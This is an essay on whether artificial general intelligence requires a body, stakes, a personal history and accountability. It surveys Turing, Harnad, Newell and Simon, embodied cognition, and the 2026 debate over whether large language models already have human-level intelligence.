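# Does general intelligence require a body, stakes and lasting relationships?

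## The question and the words it turns on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human breadth and depth of ability. People disagree about what that breadth includes. Some count only cognitive performance, so software alone could qualify. Others hold that a general intelligence needs a body, something to lose, a place in a society, or a past that other people can hold it accountable for.

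Suppose an engineering firm uses an AI system as a remote consultant. The system reads drawings, writes and tests code, negotiates with suppliers by email and produces reports that senior engineers sign without changes. It has no body and acts only through software on rented servers. It also has nothing obvious to lose. If a bridge design is wrong, the firm pays and the engineer who signed it may lose a licence, but the consultant carries on as before. It has no past that anyone can hold it to, either. A client who returns in spring to complain about advice from the autumn may reach a new copy with, at most, a file of notes on the matter. People who call this consultant a general intelligence are judging it by its work, while those who disagree could have any of several different objections.

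Existing systems make the example less fanciful than it once was, and the plainest evidence comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and a day later independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had passed it. In September OpenAI, a rival developer, had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the full conjecture, followed in October,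 and human experts have since analysed and understood it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Some people wonder whether the Riemann proof is the beginning of superintelligence, as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) noted, but that is a large step from one field. The proof shows great depth, while the dispute over AGI is mostly about breadth. Claude also had a human partner, and mathematics is the field where a body would seem to matter least.

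### The terms

Claude is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text, often with images and sound added, and is then trained further to converse and carry out tasks. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, through software tools or a robot, rather than only answering questions. The consultant is an agent in this sense.

AGI did not always mean something that could sit behind a screen. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and have a fight, a list that takes in a body and a society without any fuss. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* gives the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account of what happened next. When it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects,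 common definitions lost their connection with the physical world, and AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. If she is right, the body dropped out because it was hard to build, and nobody had first shown that intelligence could do without it. (That doesn't make the narrower definition wrong.)

Embodiment, in the broadest sense, is having a body through which a system senses and acts, but people disagree about what counts as a body. Engineers usually mean a robot. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines the field by a closed loop of perception, cognition and action in the physical world, where a machine's shape, sensors and motors limit what it can learn. It rejects as reductionist the idea that installing a large model on a robot is enough. A body can also be simulated, as when a figure in a physics simulation pushes a virtual block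 and registers that it falls. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) counts both virtual and physical embodiment as sufficient for intelligence, but neither as necessary.

Enactivists require much more than either. Enactivism is the view that cognition is the activity of a living being maintaining itself in its surroundings, so the body that counts is one that has to keep itself alive. This includes homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions such as temperature or energy within the limits needed to go on existing. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the body of most robots as mainly an interface for carrying out policies that the software has already computed. Giving the consultant an arm and a camera might therefore satisfy a roboticist without answering the enactivist's objection.

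A system has stakes when it has something to lose, so that outcomes matter to the system itself. Developers train many AI systems with reward signals, which make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less so, but this doesn't settle whether anything is at stake for the system. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a machine that learns from punishments and rewards in this way, and remarked that the definitions do not presuppose any feelings on its part. Feelings may not be the right test of stakes either, since a bacterium can die and presumably feels nothing.

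A personal history is a continuous past of experiences, choices and relationships that belongs to one individual and shapes what it is. A log file may not be enough, because two copies of the consultant can load the same log, leaving it unclear whose past the log records. Accountability is being open to demands for explanation, blame, repair or sanction for what one did earlier. It is easily confused with the legal question of who pays. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Pei Wang lists the candidates for responsibility when an AI system acts: its developers, the people who compiled its training data, the person who prompted it, or the machine itself. A court can hold one of the humans responsible without deciding whether the machine can answer for what it did, a question that arises only for the last candidate.

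### Functionalism and the symbol grounding problem

Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. The belief that it is raining, for example, is the state that rain typically causes and that leads a person who wants to stay dry to look for an umbrella. Such a state could in principle exist in silicon as well as in neurons. Turing already had part of this idea. He pointed out that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century Analytical Engine was designed to be entirely mechanical, yet was equivalent in principle to an electronic computer. He concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and computers is only a superficial similarity, and that we should look instead for "mathematical analogies of function". In AI, functionalism usually takes a computational form, which holds that intelligence is complex information processing and that the material doing the processing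 is irrelevant. This answers the objection that the consultant is not made of flesh, but it does not show that intelligence can do without a body, because a functionalist can hold that steering a body is one of the functions that make up intelligence.

Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols and the things outside it that they stand for, and Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, explained why it is hard to achieve. A symbol system manipulates tokens by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. An outsider can read meanings into the tokens, as a reader does with a book, but those meanings come from the outsider. Harnad compared the system's position to that of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. He thought this was difficult for someone who already has a first language, though codebreakers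 manage something like it, and impossible as a way of learning a first language. He rejected the standard reply, that one need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way, because he thought finding the right way was almost the whole problem of cognition. In his own proposal, the system first forms analog copies of what reaches its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Finally, it can combine grounded symbols into new ones. A system with grounded symbols for "horse" and "stripes" can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

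Harnad's argument applies less clearly to LLMs than people who cite it tend to assume. He was criticizing symbolic AI, the hand-built rule systems of his day, and he expected a solution. He named neural networks as a natural candidate for learning the features. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) contrasts his argument with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man answers Chinese messages by following rules, without understanding them. Searle meant his argument to cover neural networks too. An LLM is a neural network, so Harnad's argument does not automatically apply to it. Still, a model whose only input has been text is in a position similar to that of the person with the dictionary.

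### Three senses of "requires"

Even with the nouns settled, the sentence "general intelligence requires a body" has three readings.

On the constitutive reading, having a body is part of what intelligence is, just as having three sides is part of what a triangle is. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) claims that physical limits, metabolic cost and the coupling of sensing to movement are "not incidental to intelligence but constitutive of it". If that is true, the consultant is not a general intelligence, however good its reports are, and no test score could show otherwise.

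The developmental reading concerns how a system becomes intelligent. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) contains the hypothesis that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, to create generally intelligent agents. One reason given is that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. This is a narrow sample, since all of those examples are animals that share an ancestor. A developmental requirement can stop applying once a system is intelligent. A child needs years of care and company to become a competent adult, but an adult who later lives alone does not stop being intelligent. A single system that became intelligent without meeting the requirement would refute it.

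On the evidential reading, the question is whether a machine needs these things to prove that it is intelligent. The "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Someone can favour this test without thinking that arms are part of intelligence. A paralysed person would fail it, and nobody would conclude that they lacked intelligence. Those who favour the test may think only that a strange kitchen is hard to rehearse for, whereas a standardised exam, as Mitchell complains, fails to separate flexible ability from regurgitated training data.

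People who confuse these readings end up answering claims that nobody made. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything and yet judges that one plus one is two, or proves that there are infinitely many primes. He also thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never develop the ability to think. These claims are consistent because the pure thinker counts against a constitutive requirement, while the human case illustrates a developmental requirement for our species. His argument is therefore compatible with evidence about how infants learn, and with a robotics laboratory's belief that machines, in practice, have to learn through bodies.

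Some of the literature slides between the claim that the body is part of cognition and the claim that it only contributes to it. Dove (2021), in *Embodied Cognition*, writes that work in this research programme shares the idea that the body or its interactions with the environment "constitute or contribute to cognition", where "or" joins a very strong claim to a fairly mild one. Critics say the programme claims a constitutive role for the body when the role is merely causal, and its proponents have replied. *What General Intelligence Requires* acknowledges the gap more openly than most. It states the constitutive claim, then grants that the evidence supports a weaker one, that human concepts rest on sensory and motor experience, and that the impossibility of a disembodied general intelligence "goes beyond the available evidence". *NeuroAI and Beyond*, by contrast, goes directly from the developmental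 hypothesis to the suggestion that embodiment may be key to moving from "simulated" to "actual" general intelligence. That distinction makes sense only if the body is part of general intelligence, because if a body is only a means of developing it, a system that developed it by other means would have actual general intelligence.

Defenders of pure software make the opposite mistake when they offer the Riemann proof as an answer to everyone. The proof counts against the idea that software must learn through a body before it can do mathematics at the highest level, but not against the constitutive claim, which isn't about performance. If no performance could count against that claim, though, the argument starts to be about how to use a word, and the claim's defenders need to give a reason for using it their way.

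### Intelligence, consciousness and moral status

In this dispute, intelligence means the ability to learn, reason, plan and solve problems across many fields. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, and it has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. People often judge these properties separately. Most people think that a mouse can suffer and that its suffering matters, but they do not credit it with general intelligence. A chess program can beat every human player, yet hardly anyone thinks it feels anything when it wins.

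Arguments about AGI still often conflate them. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) argue that the most distinctive human accomplishments, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, depend on language plus invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They attribute the current limits of chatbots to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. The events of November 2026 cast doubt on that list. The simpler reading is that a system can do work of this rank, at least in mathematics, without a body or awareness, though Alpöge may have supplied whatever Claude was missing, or Claude may have some awareness that nobody has detected.

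Consciousness is relevant to some of the arguments. If "outcomes matter to the system" means that the system feels them, then anyone who says general intelligence requires stakes must also defend the claim that it requires consciousness. Chalmers takes his pure thinkers to be conscious, with an inner life of thinking and reasoning and not much else.

### Turing on bodies and teaching

Nearly all of these distinctions appear in some earlier form in Turing's 1950 paper. He proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He wrote that the game had the advantage of drawing "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual ..." of a person. Even if chemists could make perfect artificial skin, he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine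 in it. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Contestants could brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator could not demand a practical demonstration. All of this concerns evidence of thinking. Turing allowed that a machine could lose the game and still think, because what it does might deserve to be called thinking but be very different from what a person does.

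Turing took up the developmental question when he considered how to build such a machine. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but he thought that "we need not be too concerned" about this. He cited Helen Keller, the deafblind American writer, as evidence that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

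Keller's education shows that a mind can do without sight and hearing, but not that it can do without any senses, so the example proves less than Turing wanted. As Chalmers points out, Keller had touch, smell, taste and her bodily senses, and she was not deaf or blind from birth. Her teacher reached her by spelling words into her hand. Turing's joke about schooling may be more telling. He wrote that however well engineers made up for the machine's missing legs and eyes, one could not send it to school without the other children making excessive fun of it. Better hardware would not remove that difficulty, because it concerns the machine's place among other people.

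He also doubted that rewards and punishments could teach much. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. The teacher therefore also needs "unemotional" channels, above all a language for giving orders.

At the end of the paper, Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", and he suggested two places to start. One was a very abstract activity, such as chess. The other was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought both should be tried. LLMs have followed neither route. They learned English from text, in most cases before anyone attached a camera, and so separated learning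 a language from having senses, which Turing's second proposal had combined.

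## The view that general intelligence is purely a matter of software

Turing left open what a thinking machine would have to be like inside. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, gave an answer in their Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976). They proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A symbol is a physical pattern, such as a string of bits in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into expressions, and the system has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system, people included, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organised to be generally intelligent.

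Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical hypothesis, comparable to the germ theory of disease, and accepted that it could be false. By general intelligent action they meant action with the same scope as that of humans: behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its environment "in any real situation", within some limits of speed and complexity. This definition doesn't mention a body, but the hypothesis is more connected to the world than its reputation suggests. Real situations include working in a kitchen as well as playing chess, and an expression designates an object only if it lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Newell and Simon didn't specify how the system must be connected to the object, so a keyboard might work as well as a hand.

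They also remarked that people can recognise intelligent action by its effects, whether or not a human performs it. This remark matters more to the present debate than the details about symbols, because LLMs look little like the symbol-processing programs of the 1970s, and those who credit LLMs with general intelligence argue mainly from what the models can do. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an early statement of this position, compares LLMs to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. Later machines far exceeded ENIAC in speed, memory and reliability, but ENIAC already had the essential feature of being programmable for general purposes.

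### The argument from behaviour

The most discussed version of the claim appeared in a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). The four researchers, who work in philosophy, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego, answered yes.

They start from a common informal definition: a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. This requires both breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They judge how much of each is enough by clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite their superhuman arithmetic. They admit that any exact threshold between the two would be arbitrary.

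Next they reject requirements they consider unfair. In the university's account of the article, Erika Johnson lists these as perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like cognitive architecture and superhuman ability. No individual person meets the first two, so it would be odd to require them of a machine.

The central step in Chen and colleagues' argument is to judge machines by the same kind of evidence we use for people. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer that they understand from their behaviour, their conversation and the problems they solve. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues divide it into three tiers. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025 another group at the same university had found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model,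 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading LLMs had met the first two tiers, and they did not require the third, which very few people reach. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later suggests that AI has now reached that tier too, at least in mathematics. Chen and colleagues conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

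The word "insofar" is important because the argument is a comparison. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name a difference between a person and an LLM and explain why it matters. A critic could also reject human-level intelligence as the standard. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply, describes it as a mixed collection of related abilities, so that the answer to the question is yes in one sense and no in another.

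That point exposes a weakness in the tiers. Human abilities come in familiar combinations, so we can safely assume that someone who wins a mathematics olympiad can tell an ear from a foot. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will not follow these patterns and will combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within a single field. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, gave an example from early 2026. When asked for a picture of a possum with its body parts labelled, the models drew a good possum but placed the labels more or less at random. Another commenter replied, plausibly, that this was an engineering problem and would soon disappear. Still, an exam result may be much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's, so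 a machine's breadth has to be tested directly.

### The alien, the vat and Stephen Hawking

Chen and colleagues regard the demand for a body as an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it communicated by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not diminish his intelligence. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence.

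Hawking is the only real case here, and his example gives the software view less support than its defenders need. Will Conner objected in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that Hawking was an embodied human being who acted on his own initiative, with technological help for most of his adult life. He fell ill in his early twenties, after two decades of walking, handling things and growing up among other people. Even later he could see and hear, and his body still had to keep itself alive. The example is best used as evidence for a narrower claim, that general intelligence doesn't require movement. It isn't evidence that general intelligence can develop without a body. It also doesn't count against enactivism, because Hawking had the kind of body enactivists consider necessary until he died.

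The brain in a vat seems to take away much more, but how much depends on the vat. The philosophers Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli concluded, in a summary by the education writer Stephen Downes, that envatting a brain means embodying it, because the vat would serve as a substitute body. Their concern was consciousness, and *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World* (2012) describes an enactive view on which the minimal requirements for consciousness include a living body as well as events in the brain. Downes was unimpressed, because even the simplest version of the thought experiment has some mechanism standing in for the body. His reply helps the software view in one way. If equipment counts as a body because it sends the brain the right signals, then the signals are what matter, and a computer program can receive signals too. But a brain that exchanges rich signals with its vat is a poor model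 for a program that receives typed questions.

The remaining example, the alien, is the best one because the listener has only the messages to go on. Even so, the listener brings some assumptions. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics who also commented on the article, would infer intelligence more readily in a silicon-based alien than in a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. Most people who heard sensible talk from space would probably picture a creature sending it. If they learned that there was no creature, I suspect many would still judge the sender intelligent, though no one can say more than that. Those who changed their minds would need to give a reason.

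Daniel Story, commenting on the same page, objected that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks that humans can do, which is already anthropocentric, but then call critics anthropocentric for pointing out that some of those tasks involve moving about in the world. Story wrote that the alien might well be intelligent and still lack AGI, because it lacks motor control, which he counts among the core cognitive abilities of humans. Conner similarly complained that the examples show intelligence at most, while the article's argument requires them to show general intelligence. He added that believers in embodiment do not insist on a human body, since many of them call some molluscs intelligent.

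The most promising answer to Story relies on the word "cognitive". Working out where to put one's foot is a cognitive task, unlike contracting the muscles to move it. A paralysed climber who can still talk a partner up a rock face has lost the physical ability but kept the cognitive one. On this reading, a general intelligence must match the breadth of human thinking but not of human physical skill. But Chen and colleagues never say where thinking ends. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, points out that if cognitive tasks are defined as those that require intelligence, the definition is circular. Without an independent account of what makes a task cognitive, Chen and colleagues have excluded physical skill from AGI by choice, and Story is entitled to include it.

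### The oracle that only answers

Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task. But they argue that intelligence does not require autonomy, since an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when consulted would still be intelligent. They say autonomy matters for moral responsibility, which they treat as a separate question.

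Conner wrote that he would press a student for far more argument than this, and a commenter on Leiter Reports developed the objection at length. The commenter argued that a calculator is good at arithmetic but serves its user's purposes, and that even if it were competent in every field, somebody would still have to tell it what to do. General intelligence involves coping with novel and open-ended situations in which nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system must be able to work out what is worth doing. The commenter also called the oracle a bad example, because people supposed that a god was behind it, and a god who stays silent until asked has chosen to stay silent.

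Another participant replied that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals, keep track of them and return to them after a dead end. Companies probably limit the models' independence because they want predictable products. Researchers have also experimented with "autotelic" agents, which generate their own goals. This answers the part of the objection about means. A good engineering consultant doesn't need instructions for every step, and an AI agent can also choose its own steps towards an end that someone else has set.

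The objection may ask too much if it requires an intelligent system to have final ends of its own. A chemist who spends her career on problems her employer picks is no less intelligent than a colleague who picks his own. The objector can answer that she has ends of her own when she goes home. That is true, but the objector still has to show that those ends belong to her intelligence and not just to her life. Newell and Simon never settled whether the ends must be the system's own. In one passage they measured intelligence by success in achieving "stated ends", and in another they wrote of "the ends of the system".

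### Whether the right output is enough

Maudlin's main objection would apply even to a machine that matched people at every task. An enormous look-up table that listed a suitable reply to everything anyone could type would pass any test conducted through a keyboard. Yet nobody would call the table intelligent, and only the people who filled it in would deserve credit for its replies.

No one could build such a table. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are 30<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>1477</sup>, possible messages of a thousand characters, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin accepts this but thinks it is beside the point, because the table still shows that an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right output. How large such a system has to be is then an open question, and he thinks LLMs prove that it can be quite small.

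He is right that good output does not by definition amount to intelligence. But Chen and colleagues use behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and the size of the table matters a great deal to the strength of that evidence. No device can store all the replies, so one that keeps answering new questions well must be working the answers out in some way. The credit cannot always go to whoever supplied the answers, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to put into a table before November 2026. Maudlin also cites LLMs as proof that an unintelligent system can be small, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he set out to show.

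His better argument is that a system's history also counts as evidence. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but would stop trusting the glance on learning that many people had spent years making convincing fakes. In the same way, it is relevant that an AI system did not grow up or go to school. The natural response is to look inside the system, as the shopper might cut open the fruit, and researchers have begun to do this. One commenter on Leiter Reports cited studies of induction heads, small circuits inside LLMs that pick up a new pattern from the prompt and continue it, as evidence that the models do more than blend their training examples. Such findings can't show that a model thinks as people do, but they do make the look-up table a poor comparison.

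In April 2026, Nature published a related objection, *AI and the human mind*. In it, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and LLMs as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Engineers built LLMs to predict text, and in Vannacci's view this known mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. To establish that a system has AGI, someone would have to show that the mechanism could not fully account for what the system does.

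It is hard to see how anything could pass that test. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, people would fail it too, but nobody would conclude that they had never been intelligent. Text prediction also describes what engineers trained the network to do, but doesn't explain how the trained network does it. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Newell and Simon had agreed with Vannacci that programs are not black boxes, but they concluded more optimistically that scientists could look inside them and learn how intelligence works.

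Feser thinks weighing evidence is the wrong way to decide whether computers are intelligent. He compares them to stage magicians, whose methods could only ever produce the appearance of magic, so nobody needs to ask whether real magic is the best explanation of a trick. Like Searle, he holds that computers never grasp what their symbols mean, so they can only simulate intelligence. The analogy fails for some kinds of work. A magician only appears to saw a woman in half, but a proof that passes a proof-checker is a real proof, whoever or whatever produced it. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, shares much of Feser's scepticism but grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. He sees the difference in tasks such as consoling a lonely person or studying police brutality, where he thinks it matters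 whether the words come from experience. Feser takes intelligence to be forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. If software cannot do this, it is because it is software, so a robot body would not obviously help.

The reply that attracted most attention, Gary Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, disputes the evidence instead. It is the long version of a response in Nature that Marcus, a psychologist, wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. They hold that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on benchmarks, which developers can train their systems to pass. They also describe an experiment in which LLMs and people judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts,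 which hid a difference in how they judged. Where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident answers even when the input flagged the uncertainty.

Some of their case has dated quickly. They wrote that LLMs struggle with long chains of reasoning, and they played down AI solutions to open mathematical problems as recombinations of known techniques, sometimes applied to problems that were merely obscure, a description that doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis. Their criticism of LLMs' robustness has held up better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that human-like behaviour in LLMs is often brittle, that small changes can make the models go wrong, and that what they state in text is sometimes inconsistent with what they do as agents.

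Better tests could measure robustness, though, and robustness does not require a body. Marcus and his co-authors deny that AGI has arrived, but this is compatible with its arriving later in software. *What General Intelligence Requires* goes much further, arguing that benchmark gains are no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks do not assess them. A more reliable chatbot would partly answer Marcus's objection but would not address this one.

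### Grounding without a body

A month before the Nature article, Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California had made a different case for software. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* starts with what intelligence is and does not address whether any current system has it. Ma and Narayanan collect five established definitions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, for example, concerns achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and the psychologist David Wechsler's concerns acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with one's environment. They draw four properties from these definitions: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They claim that a system with all four would count as intelligent under all five definitions.

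They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since LLMs learned to predict language from the statistics of text alone, but that motivation does. A system that only predicts has no reason to prefer one symbol to another. To pursue a goal, it must rank some states as better than others, and that ranking has to come from things outside the symbols. They treat even survival as one more goal, though a difficult and long-lasting one. To understand causes, a system must act, observe what changes and learn which changes it caused. This requires an environment with consistent rules, but the environment can be digital. Learning from experience requires a grounded way to tell good states from bad and a method for reaching the good ones. Programs that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by trial and error had both, and they had no bodies.

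Their example of a bodiless intelligence is an LLM agent on a server that has to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It stores its memory in files and codes its own tools. It might sell bug fixes, data processing or small programs, compare the average return from each, and then expand the most profitable one or try something new. A cooperative human sets the goal and carries out specific requests, such as transferring money, verifying an identity online or getting past a website's checks for bots, but all the ideas must come from the agent. The example is less purely digital than it looks, because the human provides a body and a legal identity when the task requires them. That need not count against the agent's intelligence, since Hawking relied on assistants too.

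Ma and Narayanan's argument also has a gap. They examine the four properties one at a time and find that none requires a body, but this does not show that software could combine all four across the full human range. The Go program, for example, learned from experience, but only in a world that consisted of one board. They anticipate part of this objection and reply that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, so an agent in a digital environment does not need physical intuition. The reply is consistent, but it defends a claim about intelligence and does not answer Story's point about AGI, because an agent could master the internet and still fall well short of human breadth.

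Ma and Narayanan's definition clearly decides part of the matter in advance. Before they introduce their four properties, they set aside affect, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as properties of humans rather than of intelligence. They write that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. Their definition therefore excludes the view that intelligence grows out of caring about something, and the view that choosing goals is part of it. They can reply that they took the four properties from five definitions that other people had already accepted, none of which mentions feelings. This is a fair defence of leaving out affect, but a weaker defence of leaving out the creation of goals, because "to act purposefully", in Wechsler's phrase, could easily mean acting on purposes of one's own. They acknowledge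 that different definitions could lead to different conclusions.

More surprisingly, Ma and Narayanan concede that AI will probably arise first in embodied form, because a consistent simulated environment is so complex to build. If Chen and colleagues are right, that prediction had already failed when Ma and Narayanan made it. Their own example also weakens it, because the agent earns its living on the internet, which nobody had to simulate. The concession is more convincing for knowledge of the physical world. Ma and Narayanan cite systems that learned about gravity from visual input alone, but they allow that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition.

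## The view that intelligence needs a body

Ma and Narayanan's concession covers one kind of knowledge, but many philosophers and cognitive scientists think the body matters to intelligence as a whole. Dove describes their research programme, embodied cognition, as a once-fringe movement that has reached every area of cognitive science. Its members do not all make the same argument.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people's skill at noticing what is relevant comes from their bodies' familiarity with the world, and that no set of rules could replace this familiarity. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people build even abstract concepts out of bodily experience. Enactivists argue that only a being that keeps itself going has a point of view. The first two arguments are mainly about how a mind becomes intelligent, so at most they support a developmental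 requirement. The enactivist argument is constitutive. If it succeeds, a system with no life to maintain is not intelligent, whatever it can do.

### Skill and the problem of relevance

Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, illustrates Dreyfus's worry with an omelette. Suppose a program deduces how to cook one from a list of facts. Someone must tell it that the eggs will cook faster if the heat goes up, and that nothing will change if it starts to rain outside. The number of such statements grows exponentially as facts are added. The programmer cannot simply declare rain irrelevant to cooking, because it matters if the herbs are in the garden and the cook has no coat. A rule for when rain matters would need exceptions, and those exceptions would need exceptions of their own. AI researchers call a narrower version of this difficulty the frame problem.

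A human cook never goes through such a list. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus explained this with ideas from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, philosophers who described experience as people live it. An experienced cook notices a smoking pan, and not the weather, before any reasoning starts. He and his brother Stuart later described how people develop this kind of skill. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and often can't state any rule. The brothers concluded that people rely on rules mostly as beginners, and that AI researchers had mistaken the beginner's method for the expert's.

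Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar view by building robots. Most robots of the time turned their camera images into a central model of the room and planned a route through it before moving. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks proposed to leave out the model. He linked sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours, each of which could run without the layers above it. In one early robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. One part of Herbert found a can with a laser and steered the robot until the can was straight ahead. That part sent no message to the arm, which started to reach when its own circuits detected that the wheels had stopped. Herbert kept no map,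 so it did not have to update one when somebody moved a chair.

Brooks also argued from evolution. It took billions of years to produce animals that could sense and move about, but comparatively little time to get from there to language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can sense and move, so engineers should start with something like an insect. LLMs are evidence against this claim about the order of development, because they acquired language and expert knowledge first, without being able to do simple physical tasks such as fetching a can.

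Dreyfus admired the robots' lack of central models but later complained that they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. Herbert, the can-collecting robot, never had to recognise when cans should be left alone, for example because they were evidence in a burglary. It avoided the problem of relevance because very few things mattered to its task.

Still, Herbert is useful against a more recent argument that no computer could cope with the world as we do. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Jonathan Simon (2024) describes and disputes this argument, which comes from Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. They argue that computers can't accurately model some complex systems, because tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later, yet people cope with such systems all the time. They conclude that our brains are not computers, since a computer could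 cope only by modelling some of these systems accurately. The argument is weak where it assumes that a computer has to model what it copes with. Herbert ran on ordinary processors and got by in an office full of unpredictable people without modelling any of them.

Dreyfus thought that his argument applied to neural networks as well as to hand-written rules. In 1988 he and Stuart Dreyfus accepted that these networks, which learn from examples, might avoid the need to spell everything out. But there are countless ways to generalize from any set of examples. They argued that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a body like ours, with similar movements and a similar vulnerability to injury.

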